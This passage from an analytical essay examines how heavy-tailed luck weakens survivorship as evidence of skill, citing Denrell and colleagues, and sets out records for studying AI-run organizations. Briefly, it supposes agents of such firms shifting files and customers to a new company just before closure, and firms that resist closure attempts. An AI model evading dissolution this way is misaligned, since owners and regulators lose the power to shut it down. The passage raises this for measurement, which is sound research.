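This happens because each round removes the worst performers, so the performance needed to survive keeps rising. When survival requires performance above 1, skilled firms need luck above 0 and unskilled ones need luck above 1. With the heavy-tailed distribution in the simulation, half of skilled firms and a quarter of unskilled ones have enough luck, so two-thirds of the survivors are skilled. When survival requires performance above 10, skilled firms need luck above 9 and unskilled ones need luck above 10.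 About 3.5 percent of skilled firms and 3.2 percent of unskilled ones have enough, so only 53 percent of the survivors are skilled. With a normal distribution, luck above 10 is so much rarer than luck above 9 that nearly every survivor would be skilled.

The share of skilled firms doesn't fall back if firms redraw their luck every period, even when luck is heavy-tailed, because each period is a new test that skilled firms are more likely to pass. Suppose skilled and unskilled firms start in equal numbers, with a 95 percent and an 85 percent chance of passing each test. About 36 percent of the skilled firms and 4 percent of the unskilled ones would pass twenty in a row, so skilled firms would make up 90 percent of the survivors. When luck lasts for life, each round applies a stricter cutoff to the same skill and luck, so passing all twenty is no more evidence of skill than passing the last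 one.

According to Denrell and colleagues, the decline also requires that skill make only a limited difference to performance and that survival depend on beating other firms. If every firm above a fixed level of performance survives, the share of skilled firms doesn't fall. Copying prevents the decline only if it is nearly universal. In their simulations, the share still fell when newcomers had a 90 percent chance of copying a survivor's skill, but not when they always copied.

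Early luck may have lasting effects in markets where early popularity attracts more customers. It might also last for an AI-run firm that happened to win a very large, long-term contract in its first month. The firm's long survival would then be weak evidence that its charter or its agents protect it. A better test is how such firms do once their early luck no longer helps, for instance after the contract ends. A researcher should also include firms that failed, since some of them may have had the same charter.

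### Records for AI-run organizations

Ordinary financial accounts would not be enough to run these tests on AI-run organizations. A researcher would need:

- A complete list of organizations with their founding dates, including those that closed within weeks.
- The date and cause of every closure, with separate categories for bankruptcies, mergers, owners' decisions and regulators' orders.
- Attempts at closure that failed. An organization that nobody has tried to close may be long-lived without being hard to close.
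- Yearly measurements of reserves, contract terms, hosting arrangements and powers of dissolution, from founding until closure.
- The source of each newcomer's prompts, software, charter and contracts, including whether the founder bought them from a vendor.
- A dated log of later changes to these, with who or what made each change and why.
- Assets and sales, so that the researcher can weight organizations by size as well as count them.

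The researcher also has to decide when two records belong to the same organization. If agents move their files and customers to a new company just before the old one closes, a company register will show a closure and a founding, even though the files show one continuous business. Running the analysis with the two companies counted first as one organization and then as two would show whether the result depends on that choice. Matching files could also help trace a newcomer's origin if its founder won't disclose it, but a match alone can't show whether one firm copied the other or both bought the same package.
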